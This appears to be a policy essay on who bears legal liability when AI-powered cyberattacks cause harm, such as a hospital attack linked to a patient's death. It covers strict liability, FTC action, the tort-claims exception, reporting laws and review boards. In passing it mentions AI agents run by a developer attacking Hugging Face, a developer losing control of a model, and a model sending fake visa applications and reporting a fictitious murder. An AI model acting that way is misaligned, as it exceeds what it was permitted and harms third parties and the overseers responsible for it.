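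In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to dynamite blasting. Under this rule, whoever carries out a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were, because precautions cannot remove all the danger. Juries would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research. Porcaro would make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable. This suits the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran the agents and set their test. It would not help the stroke patient's family, because the criminals hosted and used the model themselves. Courts could extend the rule to anyone who publishes a model's files, but then a university might have to pay for crimes committed years later with a model it gave away. An American judgment would also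 be hard to collect from the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models.

Even a developer within reach of the courts might not be able to pay for a disaster. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that specialist insurers put the biggest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models only up to $50 million. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, which would protect victims but make taxpayers pay for a developer's carelessness.

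The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act without waiting for a victim to sue. On 30 September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the commission is preparing for legal action over product safety. The FTC can order a company to change its practices, but it can usually fine the company only for later breaking that order.

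The investigation could give the September accord more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories promised controls to prevent their models from hacking other systems. If a company advertises such controls and doesn't have them, the FTC could call that deceptive. But a one-page promise to the president may be too vague to support that claim, and the commission would have to show that the promise misled consumers.

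### The software maker

The maker of the remote-access program has a strong defence because it offered a patch a year before the attack. Software licences usually limit what a business customer can claim, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not allow anyone to sue under it for negligent software design. The family never signed the licence, so they could try a product liability claim under state law. They would have a much better chance if the maker had known about the flaw and kept quiet.

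In 2023, the Biden administration proposed that Congress make companies liable for selling insecure software, but Congress didn't pass such a law. The idea is appealing because a software maker can fix a flaw once for everyone. However, the law would have to distinguish a careless maker from one whose product had a flaw that only a frontier model could find.

### The hospital chain

The chain is the easiest defendant, because it is American, is probably insured and didn't install an available patch. Whether that was negligent depends partly on what careful organisations do. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI urged organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous patching that deals with the greatest risks first. A hospital that was a week late could plausibly argue that it was testing the patch, but this chain missed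 even the old quarterly standard four times.

The hospital might still have a defence if the patch would have disabled its scanners. The family must also show that the woman would probably have survived the shorter journey. Teiranni Kidd made a similar argument in a real lawsuit against an Alabama hospital that suffered a ransomware attack in 2019. She claimed that staff had missed warnings from a fetal heart monitor because the attack had cut off their displays. Her daughter was born with severe brain damage and later died. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

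Federal health privacy rules require hospitals to assess and reduce the risks to their electronic records, and the health department can fine those that don't. Under a law passed in January 2021, the department must consider whether a hospital had followed recognised security practices for the previous 12 months. This leniency is sensible because a hospital must have followed those practices before the attack to qualify for it.

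### The government and the discretionary-function exception

The family might also blame the federal government, perhaps because CISA, the civilian cyber agency, never warned the hospitals, or because the NSA had known about the flaw for years. People can generally sue the United States only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets them seek damages for injuries caused by federal employees' negligence, roughly as they could from a private employer.

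The act has an exception for "discretionary" functions, which protects officials' policy choices even if they abused their discretion. For example, people can sue if a careless postal driver hits them, but not if a decision to close a post office harms them. Judges ask whether the official had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind that involves weighing social, economic or political considerations. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a family claimed that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without required test data. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because officials have no discretion to skip a compulsory step.

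The exception would probably defeat most of the stroke patient's family's claims:

- If CISA used its reduced staff to protect power stations before hospitals, it made a choice about priorities.
- If the NSA kept the flaw for spying, it weighed intelligence against public safety. The government could also refuse to release secret evidence.
- If the NSA tested the model under the June order and raised no objection, it used its judgement, and the order gave it no new power to block the release anyway.
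- If a compulsory instruction told a CISA employee to phone the hospitals within a day of detecting the intruders, and he forgot, the exception might not apply. The family would still have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for the same failure.

A voluntary review protects the government from lawsuits as well as from political blame. If a law required officials to complete specific tests before a model's release, a victim could sue the government when officials skipped one. Cautious government lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague duties. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters less to the officials themselves, since the Treasury pays the damages.

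The outcome against each party could change with a single fact.

| Party | Best defence or protection | Fact that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Lives beyond the reach of American police | A member travels to a country that extradites |
| AI developer | Criminals altered the model | The developer's own agent carried out the attack |
| Software maker | Offered a patch a year earlier | It had hidden the flaw from customers |
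| Hospital chain | The patch might have disabled equipment | It had tested the patch without problems and never installed it |
| Government | Officials made a policy choice | An employee skipped a compulsory step |

### The 12-month limit

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force met to discuss how to get companies to report AI-powered attacks. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Emil Michael of the Pentagon described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

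A statement the next day encouraged regulators to be lenient for at least 12 months with organisations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes its warning that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing". The unnamed official in Bloomberg's report also mentioned 12 months, with a possible extension, but the report presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to admit serious incidents.

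The relief seems meant mainly for victims. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, quotes the statement's reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That describes a hospital or a bank much better than a company whose agents attacked someone else. The task force had been sterner with developers in October, when it told them that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that it didn't specify any penalties.

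"Limit on liability" also overstates what the task force can do. It can urge federal agencies to hold back, but it can't stop patients from suing or states from enforcing their own laws. At most, the hospital chain could get a smaller fine from the health department. Even a smaller fine would be generous, because leaving a serious flaw unpatched for a year was unreasonable before AI too.

Uren supports short-term leniency because he thinks it would be perverse to punish victims for security that was adequate a year ago. But he prefers a policy that pushes organisations to adapt, for instance by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI in their defences. Organisations given a 12-month reprieve with no conditions could put off adapting until it ends.

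### The law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA, already protects companies that share technical details of attacks, such as the address an attack came from or the code it used. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections: companies are safe from antitrust suits over the exchange, they keep their trade secrets, and journalists can't obtain the material through freedom of information requests. The law also protects companies that monitor their own networks for threats. It overrides conflicting state laws, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as critical to companies' confidence.

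The protection covers sharing information about a breach, but not the breach itself. If the hospital chain sent the attackers' code to the government on the first day, nobody could sue it for that, and other hospitals might block the same attack. But the family could still sue over the missing patch.

The law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. It lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and again for a few days early in 2026, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods since. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) names Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the homeland security committee, as the main obstacle to a longer extension, because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech. The annual defence bill offers the best chance of a longer extension. The House version would extend the law through 2035, but a Senate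 vote to start debate failed in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Industry groups warned in July that a lapse would put Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, "fundamentally at risk". They have an interest in keeping their protection, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse appeared to have had little effect on sharing. But companies could expect Congress to fix that lapse quickly. If they thought the protection was gone for good, they might share less, and they might be especially reluctant to tell Gold Eagle about their unpatched flaws.

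### Protection or penalties?

Suppose the hospital chain discovers a small breach that nobody else has noticed. If it reports the breach, it expects to pay $10 million in fines and damages. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the breach will come out anyway and cost the same $10 million, so the expected cost of silence is $3 million. The chain will be tempted to hide the breach. Legal protection could change that by bringing the cost of reporting below $3 million. An additional $24 million fine for concealment could also change it, by raising the expected cost of silence to $10.2 million (0.3 × (10 + 24)).

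Protection and fines affect patching differently. Suppose the chain could cut its annual risk of a breach from 20% to 5% by spending $1 million a year on faster patching. If a breach costs it $10 million, faster patching saves an expected $1.5 million a year, which is more than the patching costs. If a breach costs it only $3 million, the expected saving falls to $450,000 and the chain won't pay for faster patching.

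The argument for fines is weaker when a hospital chain can hide its breaches, because the chain already expects to pay only $3 million for each. Offering it protection in exchange for a report wouldn't further weaken its incentive to patch. Protection does more harm after an attack that the chain couldn't have hidden, such as one that closes hospitals for nine days. Leniency therefore makes most sense for flaws and breaches that would otherwise stay secret.

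There is some evidence that companies hide cyberattacks. LawAI notes that most organisations kept quiet about ransomware and spying when they had no duty to report, because they feared bad publicity, lawsuits and regulators. Insurers then struggled to estimate how common such attacks were. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, uses the same argument for protecting companies that report flaws to Gold Eagle.

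Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues in the group's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that limiting big technology firms' liability now could make matters much worse. He was criticizing a Senate bill on telecoms security, not the task force's statement, but his objection applies to any broad immunity, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit has less reason to spend money on security. Heavy fines for concealing breaches may also discourage companies from looking for them, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't found.

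ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes another option, a no-fault fund that compensates people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was to blame. The stroke patient's family would get money quickly instead of spending years in court. But a fund that charges careful and careless companies the same would do nothing to prevent future attacks.

The most promising arrangement combines a duty to report attacks with narrow protection for the report. Congress chose this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Covered operators must report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Regulators can't base a penalty on information they got only from the report, and plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence, but both can use the same facts if they get them elsewhere. The duty depends on a detailed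 rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline for writing it.

### Reporting duties for AI developers

The 2022 act applies to victims of attacks, so a developer that discovers its own agent has attacked someone may have no federal duty to report it. Clayton's task force is considering such a duty. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

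California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so that clause probably didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. It also covers catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One death after a hospital attack is far below that threshold. A wider definition would produce more reports of harmless mistakes, but studying near misses is often the least harmful way to learn how a disaster might happen.

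Democratic representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict, so California and New York could keep any tougher rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. Unless the bill passes by early January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats will have a majority in both houses but too few votes to override a Trump veto.

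Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require essential services and their suppliers to send regulators a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a full report within 72. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill would extend the rules to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT, which makes sense because one such company can give an attacker a way into hundreds of customers. It left out most central government departments, so it would not have obliged the Department for Work and Pensions to report November's attack.

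British regulators can also hold individual managers in finance responsible. The risk of losing their jobs gives these managers a stronger reason to ask about missing patches than a possible fine for their employer would. On 23 November 2026 the regulators began consulting on guidance about cyberattacks, which would influence how they judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). The law firm also warns that shutting systems down to stop an AI agent could breach a bank's duty to keep services running.

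### What an independent investigator adds

A lawsuit can compensate the stroke patient's family, but if the parties settle, other hospitals may never learn what went wrong. Regulators mainly ask whether somebody broke a rule, and companies have good reason not to tell them embarrassing details. An independent investigator can concentrate on the cause. She might find that the hospital chain skipped the patch because it had no spare system to test it on, or that CISA's warning went to an employee who had left. Thousands of other hospitals could then check for the same problem.

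The United States had such an investigator for about three years. The Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry, and modeled it on the board that investigates plane crashes. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, in the summer of 2023. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

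The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The company had publicly suggested an explanation, later realised it had no evidence for an important part of it, and took months to correct its statement. Neither customers nor Congress could easily have discovered this. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility before a House committee that June, and the company tied part of its executives' pay to security.

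The board had serious weaknesses. It couldn't force anyone to give evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Some members worked for firms that competed with the ones it might investigate. Biden's order had also told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies through a supplier's software, but it never reviewed that hack.

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American phone companies, and never finished. The department said it wanted to stop misusing resources. Nothing suggests that it was targeting this inquiry, but the dismissals left nobody outside the agencies and phone companies to explain the failure in public.

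The administration doesn't appear to have created a replacement. A group of Democratic senators asked the department in 2025 to bring the board back. In 2023 the department itself had asked Congress to establish the board in law, which would have made it harder for a later administration to close, and to let it demand evidence.

Australia has since created a Cyber Incident Review Board that can't assign blame, and Wilson and Uren (2026), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, expect this to limit its success. One argument for the restriction is that engineers speak more freely if their words won't be used in a lawsuit. But the Microsoft report had its effect largely because it named the company and described its mistakes. An American replacement could keep witnesses' statements out of court while still publishing who did what. It would need the power to investigate federal agencies as well as companies.
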